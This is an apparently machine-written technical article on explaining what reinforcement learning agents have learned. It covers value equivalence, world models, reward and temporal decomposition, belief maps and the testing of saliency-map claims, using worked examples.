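# Explaining what a reinforcement learning agent has learned: reading and checking its world model and value function

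## What a reinforcement learning agent learns and what an explanation must match

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Such agents play Go, chess and many Atari games better than people, and engineers use them in robotics and industrial control.

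Modern agents store what they have learned in the many numerical weights of neural networks, which nobody can read directly. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such agents understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field and sorts them by whether they explain the agent's whole rule of behaviour, one stretch of its interaction with the environment, or a single action. An agent's behaviour rests on what it has learned about how good situations are and, often, about how its environment works, meaning what tends to follow from each action.

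### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition model and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition model, also called the dynamics, is written P(s′ | s, a) and gives the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. If the agent's sensors give it only part of the state, as a robot's camera does, the task is partially observable and the agent's input is called an observation.

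A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by γ per step:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 if it arrives a step later, and 0.81 if it arrives a step after that. The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Both depend on the policy as well as the environment, so changing the policy can change them even if the environment stays the same.

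The Bellman equation ties the value of one step to the values one step later. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, attach the reward to the state that the agent enters, which gives

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′.

In words: list the states that could come next, take for each the reward for entering it plus the discounted value of being there, and average these by probability. (Other authors attach the reward to the preceding state and action. Conventions also differ on when discounting starts, which can shift every value by a factor of γ, so it is worth checking before comparing two sets of numbers.)

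Many learning algorithms work by reducing the difference between the two sides of this equation. In Q-learning, after the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. This update uses the next state that actually occurred, so it doesn't need the transition model P that appears in the Bellman equation. The learned Q-values therefore depend on the environment's dynamics, but the agent keeps no record of those dynamics.

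### A four-state example

Suppose an environment has four states, S, A, B and G. From S, the action *left* leads to A and *right* leads to B. From A or B, *forward* leads to the goal G and *back* leads to S. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent's policy is to go forward in A and B.

Taking *forward* in A gives an immediate reward of 1 and no reward afterwards, so V(A) = 1. V(B) = 1 for the same reason. Taking *left* in S gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with value 1, so Q(S, *left*) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Q(S, *right*) is also 0.9, so V(S) = 0.9, and a step back from A or B has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

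An analyst who has all six Q-values still cannot tell from them where *left* leads. The six values would be exactly the same if *left* led to B and *right* to A, if both actions led to A, or if *left* led to A or B with equal probability. They would also be the same if *left* led straight to G about 47 per cent of the time and otherwise kept the agent in S, because its Q-value would then be roughly 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.81, which is again 0.9. The Q-values do rule out that *left* always leads to G, which would give it a Q-value of 1, or that it always leads back to S, which would give it 0.81.

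This is value equivalence: different transition models can produce the same values, so that values alone may not reveal the model. Letcher and colleagues illustrate it with a maze that has one rewarded goal. The best achievable value of each position there depends only on its distance from the goal, so Q-values show whether an action brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant positions it leads to. (They also prove that training on a varied enough set of goals can remove the ambiguity.)

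The idea started life as advice to designers. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on what planning needs and let the rest go. The formal definition uses the Bellman operator of a policy, T_π. It takes any function v that assigns a number to each state, and returns the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state. A model has its own operator, T̃_π, computed with the model's rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

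T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Each added policy or function makes the test harder, until only the perfect model passes. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers a looser requirement, that the model give each policy in Π its true value function. Even when Π contains every policy, many models can meet this requirement, and a plan that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. Such a model may, for instance, have arbitrary dynamics for a background image that doesn't affect reward.

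The four-state environment shows how much the choice of policies matters. A model in which *left* leads to B and *right* to A (the swapped model) gives all the right values for a policy that always goes forward from A and B. But it gives a wrong value for a policy that goes left from S, forward from A, and back from B. In the real environment this policy reaches the goal in two steps, so V(S) = 0.9. In the swapped model it moves back and forth between S and B forever, so V(S) = 0. This one unusual policy is enough to expose the error, but an agent normally stores values only for the policy it follows. The error can matter later if someone moves the reward from G to A, because an agent that planned with the swapped model would then go to B.

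### Where the knowledge sits in four kinds of agent

An actor-critic agent, such as A3C, learns both a policy and a value function, which is estimated by a network called the critic. In the four-state environment, the critic would assign 0.9 to S and 1 to both A and B, with no separate scores for *left* and *right*. After training, the policy can act without the critic. An explanation of the critic's estimate therefore shows how the agent rates a situation, but connecting that rating to the action takes further work.

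The Deep Q-Network (DQN) uses one network to output a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. A3C and DQN are both "model-free", meaning that neither has a separate part that predicts what happens next.

Dreamer-type agents have a world model that learns to predict observations. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats as representative of the type. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of past codes and actions, and a dynamics predictor uses that summary to predict the next code before the observation arrives. Other parts predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder turns codes back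 into observations. The policy and the critic are separate networks that learn mostly from 16-step sequences generated by the world model.

The decoder makes this kind of agent unusually easy to inspect. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five frames from a maze and a list of actions, and it generated the next 45 frames. But when DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from its policy network with no lookahead. The policy takes the model's current code and summary as input, but not a forecast. The predicted frames are therefore good evidence about the model, but they don't show whether the action depended on the predicted future.

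MuZero, by contrast, looks ahead before every move using a learned model that does not produce viewable observations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three functions. A representation function h turns past observations into a hidden state, a dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a reward and a new hidden state, and a prediction function f predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. A tree search runs g and f over many possible continuations, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Training runs the model for five hypothetical steps and compares only the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets. The hidden state therefore does not have to match the true state or contain enough information to rebuild the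 observation.

In the four-state environment, MuZero could give A and B the same hidden state without penalty, because the best action, the value and every later reward are the same from both. An analyst could not then say whether the model predicts that *left* leads to A or to B, since the model does not distinguish them. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero's model as value-equivalent. In practice this is only roughly true, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model becomes less accurate for policies unlike those that gathered its training data.

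DreamerV3 and MuZero both have an explicit world model, a separate trained part that the designers know where to find. In a model-free agent, any world model is implicit, and the analyst has to infer it from the rest of the agent.

### Two senses of "world model"

The term "world model" causes confusion. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a network contains a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, maps its internal activations to a simplified description of the current state of the world. To rule out trivial cases, they also require that no equally simple function can compute the same description directly from the input. They deliberately leave the effects of actions out of this definition.

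Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, mean a predictor. Their world model is an approximation of the transition function, P̂(s′ | s, a), that stays within a stated error of the true P. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, write the two things as separate formulas, where z is the learned internal state, o an observation and a an action:

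- state inference, q(z_t | o_≤t, a_≤t−1), which estimates the present state from the history so far;
- forward dynamics, p(z_t | z_t−1, a_t), which predicts the next state from the last one and an action.

A system for controlling robots needs both representation and prediction, and *Physical AI* (2026) treats them as interdependent aspects of one model. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Suppose that a network's activations differ reliably between A and B in the four-state environment. That shows that the network represents where the agent is, but not that anything in the network links *left* at S with arriving in A. Calling what Li and colleagues study a state representation, and keeping "world model" for a predictor, avoids confusion.

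The difference also determines what counts as a test. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes judging a representation by whether it is informative for control, explanation and intervention, and a predictor by its rollouts, the sequences of steps it simulates. A video generator can produce lifelike futures and still lose track of objects that go out of view.

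Before applying either test, we need to ask what the learned state is a model *of*. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the environment's response to any actions, the agent's own behaviour, and the joint stream of actions and observations that this agent produces in this environment. An agent that always goes left from S can predict its own future with the chain S, A, G, without representing B. In one of the paper's examples, one action resets a hidden bit at random, another holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of the bit. A model that allows for any number of holds in a row needs infinitely many states, because evidence about the bit can keep accumulating. A controller that never holds more than twice before resetting reaches only finitely many of those states.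 A compact representation inside an agent may therefore cover only what happens under the agent's usual behaviour, and may not predict what would happen if it acted differently.

### Faithfulness and accuracy

Explaining an agent's knowledge involves the environment, the agent's learned version of it, and the explanation of that learned version. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the agent actually computes. Accuracy is how well the agent's learned model or values match the real environment. In the four-state environment, where *left* really leads to A, an explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether what the agent has learned is accurate or inaccurate.

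| The agent's model: *left* leads to | The explanation: *left* leads to | Is the explanation faithful? | Is the agent accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | yes | yes |
| B | B | yes | no |
| B | A | no | no |
| A | B | no | yes |

The third row is the most worrying case because the explanation hides the agent's mistake but passes the most obvious check, which is whether it agrees with the environment. The explanation in the second row fails that check, although it is what someone needs to find the fault. The same holds for values. If a critic estimates the value of S as 0.5 when the true value is 0.9, a faithful explanation has to account for the 0.5.

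In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) write T for the true transition function and T̂ for a learned approximation, and they list fidelity and task performance as separate measures. They also warn against plausible but invalid rationalisations produced after the fact, such as fluent sentences modelled on how people explain an action. These may raise a user's trust even though nothing in the agent's decision process supports that trust.

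Methods that recover a transition model may aim at the environment's true dynamics or at the agent's subjective model, and the output does not always make clear which. Richens and colleagues aim to recover the true dynamics, assuming that the agent is competent at its goals. They point out that the same procedure recovers the agent's subjective model if one instead assumes that the agent acts competently according to that model. The procedure produces the same numbers in both cases, so what they describe depends on the assumption. Letcher and colleagues look for a transition model consistent with the agent's Q-values, and call the result one possible subjective belief of the agent. The qualifier "one possible" is appropriate because, for a Q-network in the four-state environment, the real model and the swapped model fit the Q-values equally well. An analyst who has only those values has no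 basis for calling either model more faithful.

### What the analyst has access to

An analyst with access to a network's weights and activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input) can use probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations. The agent may not use the information a probe finds, so the analyst can follow up with an intervention, which changes activations or weights to test whether the agent's output depends on that information.

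With access to Q-values alone, the analyst can get the agent's score for any action in any state but cannot see how the network computes it. The method of Letcher and colleagues needs these scores, the policy and the reward function. With access to behaviour only, the analyst sees which actions the agent takes, and may be able to choose the situations or goals. Saulières makes a related distinction between model-specific methods, which rely on a particular type of policy, and model-agnostic methods, which treat the agent as a black box.

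Working with less access to an agent has advantages as well as drawbacks. A method that uses only the agent's policy needs strictly less access than one that reads its activations, since the policy is a function of those activations. Richens and colleagues note that their method can run on an agent whose weights are private. A probe may need retraining whenever the agent or environment changes, and it can be unclear whether the knowledge it finds lies in the agent or in the probe. But behaviour can understate what an agent has learned. An agent with a good model and a poor planner acts badly, and a probe might still find the model. Behaviour is even weaker evidence in the four-state environment, where an agent may go left from S a thousand times only because of how it breaks ties.

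All of this access is to the agent, and it helps the analyst check faithfulness. Checking accuracy also requires access to the environment, or to a simulator that the analyst has reason to trust.

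## Splitting a value estimate into the outcomes it predicts

A Q-value is a single number, and very different futures can produce similar Q-values. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down has 3.52. These values show that the drone prefers to go down, but they don't show that going down gives several small rewards early while going up gives one large reward later.

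Researchers split a Q-value by type of reward, by when the reward arrives, or by the states the agent passes through. All of these splits work because a Q-value is the expectation of a sum, which equals the sum of the expectations, so any grouping of the terms still adds up to the Q-value. Learning these groups is hard, and most of the methods require control over the agent's training, not just access to the finished agent's weights.

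### By type of reward

Many reward functions are already sums. The designer of a driving agent might add a penalty for danger to a bonus for progress. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, show the agent the separate terms instead of only the total, and train one Q-function for each. For a policy π and a set of reward components C,

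Q^π(s, a) = Σ Q_c^π(s, a), summed over all components c in C.

Suppose that the driving agent is behind a slow lorry and has these estimates:

| | Safety | Progress | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Overtake | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Brake minus overtake | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The agent brakes because an advantage of 0.5 in safety outweighs a disadvantage of 0.4 in progress. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. They also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the sum of the disadvantages, because some reward functions have more than ten components. If braking also had an advantage of 0.05 in comfort, the minimal explanation would leave it out, since the safety advantage alone exceeds 0.4.

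To train the components, the algorithm finds a⁺, the action with the highest *total* Q-value in the next state s′. It then moves each Q_c(s, a) a little towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺), where r_c is the reward of type c. These targets add up to the ordinary Q-learning target. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that if the agent stores its values in a table, the total converges to the optimal Q-function and each component to its correct value for the optimal policy. This requires the usual conditions for Q-learning, such as trying every action in every state again and again. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so their components need checking.

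### Components learned for a different policy

The choice of a⁺ determines whose behavior each component's estimate describes. In the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), an earlier method for speeding up learning, each component uses its own best next action instead. The safety component then estimates value for a driver who cares only about safety, and the progress component for one who cares only about progress. The real agent drives like neither, and the sum of the components generally overestimates the reward it will collect.

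Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. They computed the exact component values of each agent's current policy and compared them with the learned ones. The average error fell to nearly zero with their update but stayed large with HRA. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. The component values explain this behavior. Taking the treasure would end the episode, so for every other action the gold component still included gold that an agent seeking only gold could collect. The treasure component for those actions also included the treasure, so moving into the wall had a higher total value than taking the treasure.

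A milder mismatch can arise with SARSA-type algorithms, which learn the values of the policy that gathers the data, random exploratory moves included. If the agent stops exploring after training, its components still include the cost of accidents that it no longer has. (In Cliffworld this made almost no difference.)

Good performance doesn't rule out these problems. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) bases its explanations on HRA and reports that, in a highway-driving environment, HRA learns roughly as well as an agent without decomposition. An agent can do that even if its components describe policies it doesn't follow.

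### Checking components when exact values are out of reach

In larger environments, a quick check is whether each component has the right sign. A component made up only of penalties should never have a positive value, yet Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for a velocity penalty in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They traced these to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. Such an error would have been very hard to notice in the total value.

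A more thorough check is to run the agent and compare each component's prediction with the actual return from that component. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with an actor-critic agent in Lunar Lander. Most components matched, but the prediction for the landing reward went flat at the end of the episode. The simulator gives that reward many steps after touchdown, and the observations stay constant until then, so the network could not predict how close the reward was. The predictions improved markedly after the researchers added a timer that starts when the craft stops moving.

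To avoid overestimates, their agent trains two critics and uses the lower value. This can also stop the components from matching the value that the agent acts on, if the lower figure is taken for each component separately. Suppose one critic gives −0.1 for safety and 0.5 for progress, a total of 0.4, and the other gives −0.2 and 0.55, a total of 0.35. The lower figures are −0.2 and 0.5, a total of 0.3, which matches neither critic. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore take all the components from whichever critic has the lower total. The algorithm also rewards the agent for varying its actions, and they count this bonus as one more component, because without it the components would add up to less than the agent's value estimate.

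The size of a component can be misleading even when the component is correct. If staying on the road adds 10 to the value of both braking and overtaking, it can be by far the largest component, but it doesn't affect the choice between them. For continuous actions such as steering angles, MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's *influence*, which is how much leaving it out changes the direction in which the policy would shift its action.

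### Reward terms that mean nothing to the reader

Designers often add small rewards, called shaping rewards, to guide learning towards the real goal. In Lunar Lander, the craft receives them for staying upright, slowing down and approaching the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that shaping rewards almost entirely governed the decisions of their well-trained agents, even near the ground, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. An engineer can act on this finding, but a reader who doesn't know why the shaping rewards exist may learn little from hearing that the agent fired its engine for the sake of "velocity".

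The components may also have no names. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods either need prior knowledge of the environment or split the reward without it and perform worse. When an algorithm finds the split by itself, someone still has to work out what each component stands for. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the reward function's code, identifies meaningful components and rewrites the code to return them separately. The labels are the language model's interpretation, but it is easy to test whether the new terms add up to the original reward.

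If the only reward is for winning, as in the four-state environment where only G gives a reward, the value can't be split by reward type. But reward decomposition is still in regular use. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists it as one of three groups of methods for explaining reinforcement learning.

### Fitting components to a finished controller

Operators of a working system may be unwilling to retrain it. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) leaves the controller unchanged and trains a separate network to predict its component returns. The paper tests this on two controllers. One picks the picture quality of streamed video, with reward terms for quality, quality changes and stalling. The other sets the sending rate of an internet connection, with reward terms for throughput, latency and loss.

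The method replays recorded network conditions in a simulator, lets the controller act, and adds up the discounted reward of each type from every step onwards to get the training targets. Some runs begin with an exploratory action, so that the network also learns about actions the controller would not choose. On recordings held back from training, CrystalBox had lower errors than two methods based on sampling possible futures, for all three components in both tasks and for both chosen and unchosen actions. It produced its estimates in under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds for the sampling methods.

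Patel and colleagues call this measure fidelity, but it compares predictions with actual returns, so it measures accuracy. CrystalBox does not use the controller's own value estimates. Suppose a controller lowers the picture quality because its critic greatly overestimates the risk of stalling. CrystalBox would show the small true risk but not the overestimate that caused the action.

If the agent has its own Q-values, an analyst can test for this by subtracting the sum of the components from the Q-value for each action. A remainder that is the same for every action doesn't change how the actions rank, but even a small remainder that differs between actions can reverse the ranking. In the driving example, the components sum to 0.4 for braking and 0.3 for overtaking. If the agent's actual Q-values were 0.35 for braking and 0.38 for overtaking, it would overtake, but the table would show reasons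 for braking.

When Patel and colleagues trained the explainer together with the controller on the sending-rate task, improving either one made the other worse or brought no gain. They attribute this to training targets that keep changing as the policy changes. CrystalBox is still useful for questions about consequences. It showed that a heavy penalty on stalling was the main reason a video controller lowered the picture quality in apparently good conditions. The controller did this less often when the penalty was lower.

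### By time

Temporal reward decomposition, the method of Towers and colleagues, replaces the single Q-value with a list of the rewards expected at each of the next N steps, plus one entry for everything later:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + … + γ^(N−1)E[r_N] + E[all later discounted rewards].

For the drone, going down gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, and going up gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26. Each list adds up to the action's Q-value, 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, but nobody can recover the list from the Q-value alone.

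During training, the target for the first entry is the reward received. The target for each later entry is γ times the *preceding* entry in the next state's list, because a reward three steps away from the current state is two steps away from the next one. The last entry also includes any value that would shift past the end of the list. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum to match the ordinary Q-learning target, but the list did not converge to the right values, which is unsurprising because any list with the right total would satisfy that target.

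They retrained DQN agents on three Atari games, using existing agents as teachers. In one set of runs with N = 25, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman, while their teachers scored 387, 1,324 and 2,433. Across all the settings they tried, the summed lists came close to the teachers' Q-values, and training ran about 10 per cent slower. So the method sacrifices little performance, but it explains the retrained agent rather than the original. Similar scores and Q-values make it plausible that the original agent expects rewards at the same times, but they don't prove it, since many different lists have the same sum.

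In Space Invaders the list showed predicted rewards about every 8 or 9 steps, and in Breakout about every 15, which fits the rhythm of shooting aliens and breaking bricks. These agents treat each reward as 0 or 1, so an expected reward of 0.7 can be read as a 70 per cent chance of scoring at that step. Predictions were sharp for the next few rewards and more spread out further ahead. In the submarine game Seaquest, the lists for firing now and for waiting differed by one early and one late spike and then converged, which suggests that waiting would only delay the shot. Towers and colleagues judge these lists by whether they make sense to someone who knows the game. A stricter test would play on from the same situations many times and compare the predicted reward at each step with the average reward received.

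*TalkToAgent* splits Q-values by both time and type. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) extends the idea from rewards to other outcomes, and predicts them at each future step, both for actions the policy would take and for those it would not. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the expected rewards for non-technical readers, and tests the summaries in a user survey.

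### By state visited

Neither type nor time reveals where the agent is heading. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, split the Q-value by the states and actions that contribute to it. Their belief map H(s, a) contains, for every state x and action u, the expected number of times that the agent will take u in x after starting with a in s, with later visits discounted. Multiplying visits by rewards gives back the Q-value:

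Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, u] · R(x, u), summed over all states x and actions u.

In the four-state environment, the map for *left* at S contains 1 for the present step and 0.9 for going forward in A. That forward step earns a reward of 1, so the Q-value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The two splits separate several of the models that share this Q-value:

| Where *left* leads | Q-value | Split by time | Split by state visited |
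|---|---|---|---|
| A (the real model) | 0.9 | 0 now, 0.9 on the next step | 0.9 in A |
| B | 0.9 | 0 now, 0.9 on the next step | 0.9 in B |
| A or B, equally often | 0.9 | 0 now, 0.9 on the next step | 0.45 in A, 0.45 in B |
| G 47% of the time, otherwise S | 0.9 | about 0.47 now, 0.43 later | a possible return to S on the next step |

The algorithm learns the belief map alongside the Q-values. After each step, it moves H(s, a) towards the sum of γH(s′, a⁺) and a map that is 1 at the current state and action and 0 elsewhere. It uses the same experience, learning rate and next action a⁺ as Q-learning.

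This makes the consistency proof short. Both tables start at zero, so H times the rewards equals Q. If this equality holds before an update with learning rate α, multiplying the updated H by the rewards gives (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a⁺)], which is the new Q-value. The two therefore agree after every update, including early ones when both are wrong. The proof only works if the reward is a fixed function of state and action. In blackjack, the result also depends on the dealer's hand, so Yau and colleagues added separate end states for busting, winning, drawing and losing.

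The blackjack test shows why a map that is faithful to the agent's beliefs can be more useful than one that is accurate about the game. One agent learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands and stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map overstated the chance of going bust, which explained why it stopped early. Simulating the real game would have given the correct chance and hidden the agent's mistake. In a taxi-driving task, maps for two actions with Q-values of 7.71 and 7.08 showed two different routes to the destination.

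The proof fails at its first step for neural networks, because both networks start with random weights. They may still end up close to each other, but their agreement has to be measured. The map also needs an entry for every state and action, so the method suits small environments. Yau and colleagues suggest replacing the states with a short list of human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess.

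### Why the outcomes must be recorded during training

Yau and colleagues argue that a belief map cannot, in general, be computed from a finished Q-function. In their example, an agent first chooses between an action that leads to X and one that leads to Y. From X, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1, and from Y these rewards are swapped. There is no discounting, so both first actions have an optimal Q-value of 2. Two agents with identical Q-values may therefore break the tie differently, one choosing X and the other Y. A method that uses only these values would give both agents the same explanation, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

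Q-learning loses this information because it does not record which state followed each action. A belief map records it during the update, the only time when it is available without extra work.

The theorem is stated for every environment with more than one optimal policy, but a single counterexample cannot prove a claim that broad. For instance, if two equally good actions always lead to the same place, there is no doubt about where the agent will end up. The argument also concerns only the values. It leaves open whether a network's hidden layers contain more information than its output, and whether extra information, such as the Q-values for many goals that Letcher and colleagues use, could resolve the ambiguity. An analyst who knows the real dynamics and how the agent breaks ties can simulate the future, but this shows what will actually happen rather than what the agent learned to expect.

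### Agents built to answer other predictive questions

Reward components and belief maps are special cases of a general value function, which predicts the future total of any chosen signal. *Offline Learning of Counterfactual Predictions for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines one by three choices: the signal to add up (the cumulant), the policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop counting. The result is a reward component if the cumulant is a safety penalty, or one entry of a belief map if the cumulant is 1 for a particular state and action and 0 otherwise. The cumulant could also be fuel used or time spent near a wall.

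A prediction of fuel use doesn't explain an action if the agent ignores fuel. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, prevent this by making the agent act on its predictions. One network predicts the future totals of human-chosen features, and a second network computes the Q-value from those totals alone. The second network doesn't have to be a simple sum, so to compare two actions, they assign each feature a weight by following the network's output along a straight line from one action's predictions to the other's. The differences between the two sets of predictions, multiplied by these weights, add up to the difference in Q-values, which is their condition for a sound explanation.

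The design did not reduce performance in any of the three test environments, and simulations of the agents' policies showed that the predictions were accurate by the end of training. The explanations also exposed faults in the agents. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one agent correctly pushed left when the cart was near the right edge of the track. But it also pushed left near the left edge, which sent the cart off the track. The explanation showed that the agent was attending to the pole's angle instead of the edge. In a strategy game, an agent lost its lower base because it overvalued a future attack in the upper lane. Lin and colleagues suspect that it had never lost in that way during training.

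*Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) gives an agent separate modules for different questions, such as which places it can reach within a given number of steps, how far away a goal is, and which of two goals is better. A consistency term in training penalises contradictions, such as those between the set of reachable places and the distances to them. The tests used deterministic grid worlds of up to 32 by 32 cells.

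When the agent was trained only on the questions, its predicted set of reachable places overlapped almost perfectly with the true set (0.99 out of 1), but its average return was only 0.31. Training it only to act gave an overlap of 0.72 and a return of 0.89, and training on both gave an overlap of 0.97 and a return of 0.82. The correct answers used in training came from the environment's real dynamics, so the modules' answers can be correct whatever the policy does. Unlike in Lin and colleagues' design, a separate module chooses the action without taking the other answers as input. A warehouse robot of this kind could correctly report that it can reach the loading dock and still drive somewhere else, and its answer would not explain why.

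## Finding which features of a state a value estimate depends on

Splitting a value by its outcomes shows what the agent expects, but not which parts of the present state led to that expectation. If a warehouse robot's critic gives an aisle a low value, the reason could be a spill on the floor, a low battery or the colour of the shelves. To find out, researchers highlight the parts of the input that most affect the value, divide the value among named features, or alter one feature and record how the value changes. Altering a feature gives the strongest evidence. All of these methods work on a trained agent without retraining it.

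### Saliency and attribution maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's input, usually a frame from a game. Some methods compute how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others blur or mask a small patch and measure the effect on the output. Attribution methods divide the output into shares, one for each input feature, that add up to the whole.

In 2020, researchers applied attribution to an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's output is in effect the discounted probability of completing the level. The researchers worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers, whose activations mostly tracked objects. If F(a) is the value computed from that layer's activations a, the share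 of activation i is

aᵢ × ∫ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's effect on F along the way. These totals sum to F(a) − F(0). The researchers then grouped the layer's channels into a few features, which responded to things such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the maps helped explain why. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it drifted too far right and hit the saw. The maps also explained sudden errors in the critic's value estimate. The estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. It dropped from 94 to 85 per cent when the agent, crouching against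 a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature.

It is easy to make up explanations like these after the event, so the researchers tested them by editing the network's weights. If a feature really carries the information about buzzsaws, then stopping the next layer from reading it should make the agent hit buzzsaws and change little else. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

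| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits had the effects expected from the maps. (Enemies can turn round, which may be why the last row also shows more collisions with enemies moving right.) But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them, so the edited agent must have detected many buzzsaws in some way that the maps had not shown.

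The features were also interpretable only because the training levels varied. Two researchers judged between 4 and 53 per cent of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and between 70 and 96 per cent in networks trained on 100,000. Their judgements were subjective and not fully blind.

### Testing claims based on saliency maps

Few researchers who used saliency maps ran tests of this kind. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but the papers reported further experiments for only three. Some claims could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

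Atrey and colleagues recommend making each claim based on a saliency map falsifiable by stating which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They then change the game state, using a version of Atari that lets them move objects, and check whether the saliency map changes as the claim implies. They tested three claims about actor-critic agents this way, using three kinds of saliency map.

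The first tested a popular explanation of maps from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The maps often highlight the area around a "tunnel" through the wall, and the explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when it moves sideways, but the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right.

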